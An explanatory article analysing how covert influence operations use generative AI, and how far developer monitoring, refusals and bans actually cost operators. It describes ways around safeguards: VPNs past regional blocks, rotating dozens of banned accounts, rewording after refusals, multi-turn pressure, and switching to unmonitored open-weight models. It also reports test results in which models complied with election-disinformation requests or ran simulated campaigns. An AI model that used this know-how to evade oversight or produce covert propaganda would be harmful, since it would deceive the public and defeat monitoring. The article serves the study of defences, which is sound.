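# Generative AI in covert influence operations and what access controls achieve

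## Influence operations, the work they involve, and where access can be limited

An influence operation is a deceptive attempt to shape opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Governments, political parties, exile movements and marketing firms with paying clients all run them. Researchers call the people who do the work operators. These operations long predate generative AI (software such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude that writes text or makes images on request), but operators quickly adopted it. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) described five operations that the company had disrupted within three months. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described nine more that had used Claude to target audiences on six continents.

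Both companies try to keep operators from using their models. Judging how much this hinders an operator takes more than a count of closed accounts, and it helps to know first what the work involves.

*The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) defines an influence operation as an effort to sway public debate or political decisions that relies at least partly on covert activity. The material does not have to be false. In 2016, Russian military intelligence stole real emails from the Democratic National Committee, the governing body of the US Democratic Party, and passed them to journalists through an invented hacker. A state broadcaster that publishes an article promoting its government's line under its own name is doing open propaganda, but reprinting that article on a fake local news site with the broadcaster's name removed is an influence operation. People who believe a false rumour and pass it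 on are not operators, because they are hiding nothing, though operators depend on them to spread a message further.

Fraud is harder to distinguish from influence operations by its methods. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers both, and one of its scam cases is a group, very likely in Cambodia, that posed as a dating agency for Indonesian men. The scammers invented identities, translated messages and wrote daily reports, as influence operators also do. But scammers want the victim's money, while influence operators want to change the audience's views or a political outcome, and any payment comes from a client.

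### The work, step by step

One case shows most of the steps. In 2025, ChatGPT users in several countries, including Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, campaigned for Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian arrested in Argentina as an alleged cult leader. OpenAI named the operation "Trolling Stone" because the operators also attacked the Argentine edition of Rolling Stone for its coverage.

Operators first choose a target. Rudnev's arrest gave Trolling Stone its target, but other operations have to do research to choose one. Anthropic linked one election-manipulation platform to an Istanbul technology company that had used Claude to sort census and voter data for all 222 parliamentary constituencies in Malaysia. A model can summarise public information about a place or a person and write the code that processes the data.

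Operators then plan the themes, the timing and who does what. A model can draft these plans as readily as any other office document. Anthropic found operators using Claude for instruction manuals, employment contracts and scoring sheets for ranking their own staff, work that would otherwise need office staff.

The operators then need personas, the invented identities through which they post or publish. They use models to generate names, life stories and portraits. The Trolling Stone operators ran Facebook Pages that posed as Argentine news outlets. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, built about 70 fake news sites, with articles signed by journalists who did not exist.

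A model's help is easiest to see in producing and translating content. The Trolling Stone operators turned Russian articles into Argentine Spanish. The LKM network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, sometimes rewriting the same story with opposite political slants for different readers. In 2024, OpenAI judged that its models had let operators produce more text, with fewer language errors, than they could have alone.

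Posting requires accounts with followers, and a model cannot supply an audience. It can write software that uploads material on a schedule. A man in Bangladesh who fabricated news in Bengali had a script that did this for his YouTube videos.

Models make it easy to produce replies that would be tedious to write by hand. The Trolling Stone operators generated comments under their own articles to make it look as though the articles had readers. They also left complaints about the Rudnev coverage under Rolling Stone's posts about music.

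Operators then measure their results. The Malaysian platform had dashboards, built with Claude's coding tool, that counted likes and views. Some of the figures ran into the millions, but Anthropic could not verify them. The operators could set how many artificial views a target should receive.

The last task is reporting to a superior or a client. The instructions for Trolling Stone required 20 posts a day from each fake account and a daily progress update. A model can write the update. This may be the most revealing use for an investigator, because an operator who wants help with a progress report has to describe the operation, including the parts that involved no AI.

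Social media companies divide the work of influence operations differently. Carnegie Endowment's *The Online Operations Kill Chain* (2023) sets out a scheme that investigators at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, use for threats ranging from influence operations to cybercrime. Its ten phases, as SecurityWeek lists them, begin with acquiring and disguising assets and end with "enabling longevity". They don't include measuring results or reporting to a boss, which makes sense for a company that mostly sees accounts and posts. An AI developer such as Anthropic has nearly the opposite view, because it can often watch operators build an operation but loses sight of it once it goes live.

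### The controls

An access control is any measure that limits who can use a model or what they can use it for. The earliest is the developer's decision, before the model has any users, about whether to release its weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. If the weights are published, the model is called open-weight, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it in private. Otherwise it is a hosted model, which people can use only through the developer's service, and everything they type passes through computers the developer controls.

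A regional block on a hosted model turns away users who appear to be in certain countries. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia or China, and Anthropic blocks Iran. Users usually get around these blocks with a VPN, which makes a connection seem to come from somewhere else. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes Russian operators doing this, and its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese operators doing the same. Identity checks require something harder to fake than a location, such as a phone number, a payment card or an official document. The weaker checks don't work well, and the Iranian users whom Anthropic banned had obtained foreign phone numbers.

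Developers train models to refuse some requests, but a model judges a request mostly by what the user shows it. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants, to provoke security forces into acting against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to a version that cited anonymous sources. In the Malaysian case, the operators haggled over wording after each refusal and kept building. Rewording has limits, though, since the operator in the Central African Republic did not get the list of names.

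Automated classifiers are separate programs that scan requests and answers for signs of misuse. They can detect patterns of behaviour as well as forbidden topics, and Anthropic builds new ones from the working patterns of operators it has already caught, to recognise them if they return. Human investigators then investigate what the classifiers flag. OpenAI (2025) described its approach as looking at patterns of behaviour instead of isolated exchanges. This seems necessary because a request to translate an article or tidy up a memo looks like ordinary office work unless someone also sees the many requests around it and finds the text on a fake news site.

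Investigators ban accounts when they are confident, but a ban doesn't always keep an operator out. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic expects him to try again.

Companies also get leads from one another and from outside groups. After a tip from Meta, OpenAI began investigating a Russian-linked operation in Africa that it calls "No Bell". Meta banned the Facebook Pages involved. Anthropic found the operator in Central Africa through a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group Wagner.

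Most of these controls stop working once an operator has downloaded a model. Regional blocks, identity checks and bans restrict access to a server the operator no longer needs. The developer's classifiers and investigators no longer have prompts or outputs to examine. The model will still refuse some requests, because refusals are trained into the weights, but anyone who has the weights can retrain it to stop refusing. Companies can still share leads, though only about accounts and posts, since nobody outside the operation has the prompts. The developer also cannot recall copies of the model after releasing it. If an operator uses an open-weight model through another company's service, however, that company can monitor the operator's use and ban them if it chooses to.

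### Why a ban does not measure the loss

Suppose a hypothetical team can produce 10 usable articles a day by hand, 100 with a hosted model, and 90 with an open-weight model on its own machines. The hosted model adds 90 articles a day over working by hand. But if the developer bans the team, it can switch to the open-weight model and lose only 10 articles a day, plus the time and money the switch takes. If the open-weight model were poor at the team's language and managed only 30 articles a day, the same ban would reduce the team's output by 70. In both cases, the developer would announce that it had removed one team.

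The operator's loss from a control is therefore the model's operational benefit (what it saves or adds in cost, speed, volume, quality or reach) minus the benefit of the next best option, plus the burden of switching. In its work on hacking, Anthropic uses "uplift" for the harm an attacker does with AI compared with the harm done without it. Uplift is a good measure of how much AI helps, but it overstates what a ban takes away whenever the operator has another model to use.

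Displacement is an operator's move to another model or method after meeting a control. The operator can open a new account on the same service or switch to a competitor's model. The operator behind No Bell was already using Google's Gemini for images alongside ChatGPT. Some operators barely need a model for parts of their work. The Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 promoted a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to experts on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of other people's work, which the operation could have posted without ChatGPT.

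Displacement is also hard to observe. An operator who gives up and one who moves to a private model look the same in a developer's records, because both stop using the developer's model. Threat reports, in which developers describe the misuse they have found, therefore mostly cover operators who stayed on hosted models and got caught. Occasionally an operator returns and reveals what happened in the meantime. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a smear campaign. About two weeks later, the user returned for help with a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign.

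Bans still have some value. An investigation that starts from a ChatGPT account can lead a social media company to remove the operation's pages, and publicity can ruin a front that took a year to build. Losing these accounts and this cover would hurt the operator just as much even with a perfect substitute for the model.

### The Breakout Scale

Developers usually rate the operations they find on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised in 2020 so investigators could quickly compare live operations. Its six categories are based on observable events, namely where the operators first planted a message and whether people outside the operation spread it to new audiences.

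| Category | What puts an operation there | Nimmo's example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, with no spread beyond the community where it began | A Polish campaign on Twitter in 2017 produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and was dead within a couple of hours |
| Two | Spread on one platform only, or presence on several with no spread | "Spamouflage", a pro-Chinese network, had hundreds of accounts on three platforms, and they reacted only to one another |
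| Three | Spread to new communities on several platforms | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, before the mainstream press reported it |
| Four | Mainstream media carry the message | An Iranian operation invented a story about Qatar's World Cup preparations, and Reuters briefly reported it |
| Five | A celebrity or politician repeats it | Donald Trump in 2016 repeated a debunked claim about Google that the Russian outlet Sputnik had promoted |
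| Six | A policy response or other concrete action follows, or the operation calls for violence | The leak of the Democratic Party emails led the committee's chairwoman to resign |

In 2024, none of the five operations OpenAI reported rated above Two. In October 2026 the company gave its first Five, to a Russian-run research centre in Latin America, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The rating covers the whole operation and doesn't measure how much of its reach came from a model, so the higher rating doesn't show that AI is making operations more powerful. The centre's operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports.

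The scale does not measure changed opinions either. Nimmo argues that nobody studying a live operation can practically measure a shift in sentiment, because outsiders rarely know what the operators wanted and too many other things affect what people think. Investigators can track whether a message reached new people, but an operation can rate highly with a small audience. Trolling Stone's Facebook posts typically drew single-digit reactions, but OpenAI put it at the low end of Category Four because regional Argentine news outlets had published some of its articles. In May 2016, Russian operators called two opposing rallies in Houston and told people to bring guns. This is a Category Six on Nimmo's scale, although fewer than a dozen people came to one rally and about 60 to the other.

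The scale suits operations meant to reach a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it works badly for operations with other aims, such as those that use AI personas to build relationships inside a community. In one of Anthropic's cases, operators cloned a real activist's account and held live conversations with his contacts inside Iran. A few such conversations could do serious harm that a measure of spread would not capture.

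Companies also apply the categories loosely. Anthropic rated the Bangladeshi operation Category Three because matching videos had appeared on several platforms. But it found no evidence that the videos had reached anyone beyond the channels that posted them, which makes the operation Category Two by Nimmo's definition.

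## A cost model of propaganda with and without monitored models

AI developers worried about propaganda well before their models could write it reliably. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but published only a much smaller version. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce faked posts, spam and phishing messages. GPT-2 usually took a few tries to produce a good sample, and even on well-covered topics such as Brexit, only about half of its samples were reasonable.

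OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and it hoped to allow time for a discussion of the risks. Over the next nine months it published three larger versions, a practice it called staged release, and shared the biggest ones early with outside researchers. By August, five other groups had replicated the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article on OpenAI's six-month report. A Cornell University survey made it easier to release the full model. People rated its text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, hardly more than the 6.72 for a version half the size that was already public. When OpenAI published the full model that November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but conceded that it could not know of every threat.

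By 2023 the forecasts had become more detailed. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) drew on a 2021 workshop of 30 specialists in AI and disinformation. They expected cheap text to bring in new operators and favour firms that run propaganda for hire. They also expected investigators to lose one of their best clues, identical wording pasted across many accounts.

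Goldstein and colleagues identify four stages at which someone could interrupt an operation that uses a language model: somebody builds a capable model, the operator gets access to it, the text reaches people, and those people believe it. Developers could try to make a model's text detectable when they build it, and could later restrict who uses it. Social media platforms could ask for proof that a poster is a real person, and schools could teach people to judge what they read. The report endorses no single measure and finds weaknesses in all of them.

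A developer that strictly controls access to its model loses customers, and the controls achieve little if operators can easily switch to another model that is about as good. Goldstein and colleagues still thought that restrictions would cost operators some money as long as the hosted models were clearly better than the alternatives. Micah Musser, one of the co-authors, tried to estimate how much.

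### Musser's calculation

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) compares three ways of producing short social media posts. An operator can pay people to write them, use a hosted model whose developer may detect and ban the operator, or run an open-weight model privately. With either model, a person still reads every draft and may lightly edit it before approving it. The comparison depends on eight quantities.

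| Symbol | Meaning | Values Musser used |
|---|---|---|
| w | Hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 |
| L | Posts a person writes by hand in an hour | 5 to 25 |
| α | How many times faster a person can prompt for and review a draft than write a post | 2 to 10 |
| IC | Cost of running the model for one draft | $0.0006 to $0.024 |
| p | Share of drafts that are usable | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| λ | Chance, per draft, that the hosted model's developer detects the misuse | Varied |
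| P | What each detection costs the operator | Half an hour's to two hours' wages |
| FC | Fixed cost of setting up or adapting a private model | Set for each scenario |

The wages and output quotas come from job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations, mainly the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg "troll factory". A reporter for the Russian outlet Fontanka, offered a job by an apparently related group, learned that staff had to write 200 comments a shift. Musser took the reviewing speed from studies of programmers using AI code completion, a fairly distant comparison. Since nobody outside these operations knows the true values, Musser drew 10,000 random combinations from the ranges and looked at the average and the spread.

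A handwritten post cost $0.44 on average. Using a model became cheaper once about 25% of its drafts were usable, with a 95% range of 12% to 51%. If 75% were usable, the operator saved about $3 million over a campaign of ten million posts, or around two-thirds of the writing cost, with a range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. Some states work at this scale. Musser estimated from Twitter's published data that Serbian and Saudi operations had each posted about 17 million tweets by late 2021. Most of the remaining cost was people's time, since running the model cost only about a cent per draft.

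Musser then added monitoring to the cost model. Each draft has a small chance of being detected, and after each detection the operator loses some time regaining access. A detection rate below about 0.1% per draft has little effect on the operator. The developer would need to detect about 4% of drafts to make the operator give up a hosted model with 75% usable drafts and go back to writing by hand. This estimate also has a wide range, from 0.9% to 12%.

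Monitoring costs the operator much less when an open-weight model is available. If the open-weight model is better than the hosted one, monitoring has no effect, because the operator never uses the hosted model. If it is slightly worse, the operator starts with the hosted model and switches once the bans cost more than the difference in quality. Without an open-weight alternative, monitoring could cost a ten-million-post campaign up to about $3.5 million. With an alternative that is 90% as reliable, and both models producing usable drafts more than half the time, it could cost less than $250,000. A detection rate of roughly 0.2% would be enough to make the operator switch.

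One figure in the paper seems to be wrong. Musser estimates that monitoring can cost the same campaign at most $740,000, with a range up to $3.0 million, when 75% of the hosted model's drafts and 70% of the open-weight model's are usable. But the paper's formula gives about $96,000 with average inputs, and less than $1 million even with the most extreme ones. The lower figure also fits the $250,000 result better.

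Setting up a private model costs money, which matters most to small operations. In one of Musser's scenarios, an operator spends $600 fine-tuning an open-weight model (training it further on examples of the task) until it matches a hosted one. If the hosted model's developer detects 0.1% of drafts, the $600 pays for itself after about 130,000 drafts. A smaller campaign spends less by staying on the hosted model, even with the bans. Training a model from scratch that drafts more reliably than the fine-tuned one would cost $4.6 million and take about 410 million drafts to pay off, so Musser thought even governments had little reason to do it.

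### A simplified example

This simplified example uses invented, round figures and ignores the small cost of running a model. A writer earns $10 an hour and writes 5 posts in that time, so each post costs $2. Reviewing a machine draft is four times as fast as writing a post, so each review costs $0.50. If only some drafts are usable, the operator pays for more than one review per usable post, on average.

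| Way of producing posts | Musser's formula for one usable post | Simplified example |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | w/L | $10/5 = $2.00 |
| Hosted model, 90% of drafts usable | (w/αL + IC + λP)/p | $0.50/0.9 = $0.56, before any bans |
| Open-weight model, 75% of drafts usable | (w/αL + IC)/p + FC/n, where n is the number of posts | $0.50/0.75 = $0.67, before set-up costs |

A model saves money when the cost of finding a usable draft, $0.50/p, is less than the $2 cost of writing a post by hand, so p, the share of drafts that are usable, must be above 25%. Goldstein and colleagues put the same rule more simply, saying that a model is worth using if, in the time it takes to write one post, a person can review more drafts than it takes to find a usable one. Here the reviewer can review four drafts in that time, so the break-even point is one usable draft in four.

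Now suppose that the developer monitors the hosted model and that each ban costs the operator an hour of work, or $10. At one ban per 100 drafts, a post from the hosted model costs $0.67, the same as one from the open-weight model. If bans are more frequent, the operator switches to the open-weight model. Monitoring can therefore add at most $0.11 to the cost of a post, even if the developer detects more. If there were no open-weight model, the operator would tolerate about one ban per eight drafts before going back to writing by hand, and monitoring could add as much as $1.44.

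So the operator's best unmonitored alternative caps the cost that a control can impose. In this example, the hosted model saves the operator $1.44 a post compared with writing by hand, and perfect monitoring removes about 8% of that saving. The same limit applies to refusals. If the developer trains the hosted model to refuse more propaganda requests, and its share of usable drafts drops from 90% to 60%, a post made with it costs $0.83. The operator then switches to the open-weight model at $0.67, which again adds $0.11 to the original cost of a post.

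Set-up costs raise the cap on what monitoring can cost an operator. If getting the open-weight model running costs $2,000, that adds $0.20 a post to a campaign of 10,000 posts, and monitoring can cost up to $0.31 a post before the operator switches to that model. Over a million posts, the same $2,000 adds $0.002 a post. Bans should therefore hurt small operations more than large ones, at least per post.

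Another company's hosted model would serve operators as well as an open-weight model if that company doesn't look for influence operations. The cost model therefore puts the collective action problem in the 2023 report in monetary terms. Once one developer monitors well enough to make operators leave, it gains nothing by monitoring better unless other developers do the same.

### What has changed by 2026

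Musser wrote a few months after the release of GPT-4. Since then, the best open-weight models have stayed close to the best hosted ones. They lagged by an average of about three months in October 2025, according to *Open-weight models*, a list of findings kept by the research group Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI measured a lag of four months, or 8 points on its index of general capability, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag varies by task. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Epoch AI put the lag in hacking at six to seven months in October 2026, and that the UK's AI Security Institute had earlier found four to seven.

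A short political post is now an easy task, so models that are months apart can both be good enough at it, and a lag in months doesn't translate directly into a share of usable drafts. If the hosted model in the simplified example produced 98% usable drafts and the open-weight model 95%, the most that monitoring could add to the cost of a post would fall from 11 cents to less than 2. That would happen even if the best hosted models stayed four months ahead indefinitely, because a post doesn't get harder to write as models improve. Set-up costs have probably fallen as well. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with the best models within a year.

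The gap may be wider than these scores suggest. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that hosted models are more robust and useful than open-weight models with similar scores, and that benchmarks don't capture this difference well. It should matter most to people who keep giving a model new kinds of work. An operator who only needs comments about an election would hardly notice it, but one who also wants software, research and reports might. Musser's p describes one task at a time, so the same operator could lose almost nothing by using an open-weight model for posts but a good deal by using one for code.

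Prices have fallen much further than the gap has closed. At the GPT-4 price that Musser used, a post of 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) cost about a quarter of a cent. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, lists its V4-Flash model at $0.28 per million output tokens, which makes the same post more than 200 times cheaper. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given level of performance had fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, depending on the task. This changes little for Musser's operator, because the money was going to the people who review drafts.

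Agents could change costs more, because they can do some of the reviewing. An agent is a model that carries out a chain of steps with little supervision, and researchers have begun to test how well agents can run a whole campaign. Agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a chatbot, according to the consultancy Gartner (2026), but at DeepSeek's prices the tokens for a post would still cost far less than a cent. In Musser's terms, an agent that checks its own drafts raises α. If the reviewer in the simplified example could work 40 times as fast as a writer, a post would cost 5.6 cents with the hosted model and 6.7 cents with the open-weight one. The operator would save more by using AI than before, and monitoring could add only about a cent per post.

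This assumes that someone still catches the bad drafts. If nobody does, the mistakes get posted, and an absurd or off-topic reply can reveal that a persona is fake. Small differences in reliability also add up over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes ten steps without an error about 90% of the time, but one that gets each step right 95% of the time does so only about 60% of the time. An operator who hands a whole campaign to an agent may therefore lose more by leaving the best hosted model than one who checks every post.

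### Distribution and exposure

Musser's calculation doesn't include costs after a person approves a post. The operator still needs accounts to publish it from, and Musser acknowledges that maintaining a large network of them is often more expensive than writing the content. The index described in University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* tracks one part of this expense, the price sellers charge to get a fake account through verification by text message. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom. It was $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers have to show photo ID.

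If each account lasts for 20 posts before a platform removes it, verification adds about 1 cent a post at the American price and 25 cents at the Japanese one. The Japanese figure is more than twice the 11 cents that monitoring could add in the simplified example. An operator can avoid the Japanese price on Facebook or Instagram by registering the account in a cheaper country, since most readers won't notice. That is harder on WhatsApp and Telegram, which tie accounts to visible phone numbers. In the month before national elections, prices rose by 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, and the University of Cambridge researchers think influence operations were buying.

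Prices in the same market cast some doubt on the savings Musser estimates. A 2022 study found that about ten euros bought 200 fake comments on a typical social media post, or about 5 cents each, far below Musser's average of 44 cents for a handwritten post. The comments were probably crude, but an operator satisfied with them had less to gain from a language model. On the other hand, Musser leaves out improvements in quality, which may be the main reason to use a model for operators who write badly in their audience's language.

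The cost of exposure is harder to estimate. Musser counts a detection as two hours' work at most, which leaves out the pages and front organizations that an operator can lose after an investigation. Suppose that in the simplified example one ban in 1,000 leads to exposure that costs the operator $100,000. The average cost of a ban then rises from $10 to $110, and leaving the hosted model becomes cheaper once there is one ban per 1,100 drafts instead of one per 100. An operator who foresees this switches earlier and still loses only 11 cents a post. That cap holds only for operators who know the risks and choose the cheapest option, and one who doesn't foresee exposure may lose the whole $100,000.

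Real operators often don't minimize costs. Musser notes that Russian operations were slow to take up deepfakes, and that operators may prefer a convenient tool even when another would be cheaper. GPT-2 offered an early hint of this, since OpenAI found no sign of misuse even though the model's share of reasonable samples on familiar topics was twice Musser's break-even point. Some operators do switch to models they run themselves, as one Russian-linked news network has. The Bangladeshi video-maker whom Anthropic caught went through 29 Claude accounts instead. If each of the 28 replacements took him two hours, the top of Musser's range, he spent 56 hours on them, and he may have thought that less trouble than learning to run his own model.

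## Tests of refusal, persuasion and autonomous campaigning

Musser's calculation did not determine how many of a model's drafts an operator could use, or whether the finished posts would change anyone's mind. Researchers have tested parts of both questions under controlled conditions by asking models for election disinformation, comparing machine-written propaganda with propaganda from real campaigns, and having AI agents run campaigns on simulated social media.

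### Asking models for election disinformation

In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Chan and colleagues (2024) tested 13 models released between 2019 and April 2024. They wrote DisElect, a collection of 2,200 prompts set in the United Kingdom. Half the prompts concerned false voting information, such as a wrong polling date or a claim that a library card counts as voter ID. The other half contained claims about 50 real Members of Parliament, for example that one had been arrested for drug possession. The prompts asked for four kinds of text used in an operation: the opening of a news article, a biography for a Twitter account, a tweet complaining about the news, and a reply agreeing with the tweet. Another 50 prompts asked harmless questions about elections.

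The models explicitly refused 12.4% of the prompts about politicians and 6.8% of those about voting. Only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro refused more than 10% in any part of the test. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral refused none of the 2,200 prompts, though each refused one of the harmless questions. About another fifth of the answers were "soft refusals", which avoided the task without openly declining it. These probably reflected weak models more than safety training, because the five oldest models produced 83.5% of all soft refusals and incoherent answers.

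Refusals also varied with details that had no bearing on the harm. The three models that refused most often were more likely to refuse when asked to write as a right-wing person than as a left-wing one. They also refused more often when the target was a female politician rather than a male one, or a Labour politician rather than a Conservative. An operator could often have avoided a refusal by changing one of these details.

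Williams and colleagues then asked 2,340 people in the UK to distinguish the models' text from text written by other researchers. For each piece of the operation, each participant saw 15 items from one model and 15 from people. For nine of the 13 models, participants judged the model's text to be human-written more than half the time. Llama 3's text passed as human most often, at 62%, followed by Gemini 1.0 Pro's at 59%, and both rates were higher than the rate for the human-written text. The models did worst on false news about a London election date, which needed local detail.

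People scrolling through social media would probably detect less model-written text than the participants did, since the participants knew that some of the text came from a model and saw many samples from the same one. A post can pass as human and still be dull or miss the operator's point, so these percentages are not the share of usable drafts in Musser's formula.

Phi-2, Gemma and Mistral, open-weight models small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, passed as human about as often as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. An operator who lost access to GPT-4 in 2024 could have used one of them to write equally convincing short posts in private.

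### Refusals by current models

Some current models refuse open requests for election disinformation almost every time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, includes a test with 300 election prompts that break the company's rules and 300 that don't. Mythos 5.1 gave a harmless response to 99.67% of the rule-breaking prompts and refused none of the permitted ones. Four other recent Claude models scored 100% on the rule-breaking prompts. Llama 2 and Gemma had refused many harmless election questions along with the harmful ones, a problem that newer models seem to have largely overcome.

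Longer conversations are harder to handle appropriately. When testers kept pressing over several turns, Mythos 5.1 responded appropriately in 90% of conversations, with a margin of error of five percentage points. In one conversation, the user asked for a scene in a novel with a deceptive phone call about polling places, and the model wrote the scene but left out the caller's script. In another, the user repeatedly asked for a list of invented supporters. The model kept declining, but in doing so described how someone could make one.

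If each conversation had an independent 10% chance of producing content the model should have refused to provide, an operator who kept trying would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding within seven attempts. Each attempt would also give the developer a chance to notice the account, so refusals may be more useful for alerting investigators than for stopping operators.

Newer models don't always do better, either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks after Mythos 5.1, reports that Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 in multi-turn conversations about influence operations.

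Refusals also vary between companies. In November 2025, researchers asked six consumer chatbots for health disinformation. ChatGPT and Claude resisted every type of prompt, while Copilot, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI often complied. Health is a different subject from elections, but an operator refused by one chatbot could plausibly have got the text from another. In *The Second AI Election*, Norden and Harris (2026) tested six popular models before the US midterm elections and found their election safeguards easy to bypass. This is consistent with Anthropic's near-perfect scores, because a model can refuse nearly every direct request and still comply when someone tries to get around its safeguards.

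### Why a translation is hard to refuse

All these tests depend on the model being able to detect harmful requests. A translation request usually gives no sign that it is harmful, since a journalist, a student or an exile might send exactly the same text as someone running an influence operation.

Even DisElect contains requests that could be innocent. In 200 of its 2,200 prompts, Williams and colleagues asked only for the Twitter biography of a left-wing or right-wing resident of a British town, which a novelist might also want. They acknowledge that much of the material looks innocuous. Some of the compliance they measured was therefore reasonable.

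Refusing requests on suspicion would mostly hurt people who aren't running influence operations. Suppose operators send 100 of every million political translation requests, and a filter stops 90% of theirs but only 1% of everyone else's. It would stop 90 requests from operators and about 10,000 from other people. These error rates are optimistic, because the filter would have to distinguish between requests that may be word-for-word identical.

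Looking at an account's whole history helps, but an operator can spread the work over several accounts or use a private model for the sensitive parts. Models that score high on refusal tests therefore mainly protect against people who state their purpose, as some real operators do.

### What makes a model persuasive

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether machine-written propaganda persuades people. They started with six articles that investigators had traced to covert Russian or Iranian campaigns. For each article, they gave GPT-3, a 2020 model, a sentence or two stating the main point, along with three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style. They then surveyed 8,221 Americans.

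Among people who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the propaganda's claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. When a fluent English speaker improved the prompts or threw out the weaker articles, GPT-3's propaganda could be as persuasive as the original. Musser's cost model divides the work in the same way, with the machine drafting and a person choosing.

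The roughly 19-point effect of GPT-3's articles is large, but participants answered straight after reading an article they might never have opened otherwise. The experiment also compared them with people who had read nothing, and many of the claims were unfamiliar, so the result doesn't mean that covert articles would persuade a fifth of the public. The experiment does show that GPT-3 could replace the writer of an article with little loss of persuasiveness.

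Chatbots can also respond to people's arguments. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested how persuasive 19 models were on 707 political issues, in experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. A conversation with a model changed people's views considerably more than a short written message did, and over a third of the effect remained a month later.

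Model size mattered less than many people had feared. Extra training for persuasion made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions about how to argue made it up to 27% more persuasive. The most effective instruction was to give the person lots of facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to information about the person added less than one percentage point on average.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims made by AI models and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When they told a 2025 version of GPT-4o to pack its arguments with information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. A reputable campaign would worry about these errors, but a covert operator might not unless the errors helped someone expose the fake persona.

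In one training method, the model wrote several possible replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, became about as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. So an operator with modest hardware and some technical skill could get much of the benefit of a large hosted model without being monitored by the model's provider.

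Getting people to talk is harder to automate. Unlike most targets of an influence operation, the participants had agreed to spend several minutes discussing politics. The experiment is closer to the work of operators who build private relationships, like those who impersonated an Iranian activist to his contacts, than to the work of those who post comments under news articles.

### Producing more is different from persuading more

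*Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) separates an operation's output from its effect. Generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but it is still unclear whether those campaigns influence public opinion. Threat reports mostly contain evidence about output.

The experiments don't close this gap, since their participants are all given the article to read. If an article reached 200 real people and had the same effect as GPT-3's articles in the survey, about 38 of them would come to agree with its claim, at least for the moment. If it reached nobody, writing 100 more like it would change nothing. A ban that halved the output of an operation with no audience would therefore not reduce its influence.

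Changing opinions may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Russian operations now rarely try to change what people believe and instead try to change what they talk about. A Russian campaign known as Storm-1516 invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and researchers at Clemson University tracked them from social media into Google searches. Someone who searches for a rumour and rejects it has still spent time on the subject the operators chose. More output could therefore help such an operation even if nobody believed it, though the posts would still have to reach people.

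### Running a whole campaign in a simulator

An AI agent that could find its own audience would help operators do more than write faster. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model available only to selected partners, introduced a test of this ability in April 2026. The company gave the model tools to use simulated social media platforms, where moderators and opposing users obstructed it. In one scenario, it had to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting while making the effort look like a grassroots movement. In the other, it had to find divisions between demographic groups and inflame them with emotional messages.

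The scores come from "helpful-only" versions, which have had less of the training that makes a model refuse requests, so that capability can be measured separately from refusal. Mythos Preview completed 59.5% of the 70 success criteria in the voting scenario and 42.1% in the polarisation scenario. Anthropic concluded that the model still needed a person to direct most steps and could not effectively manage a network of personas or coordinate their posts by itself. Outside evaluators reached similar conclusions.

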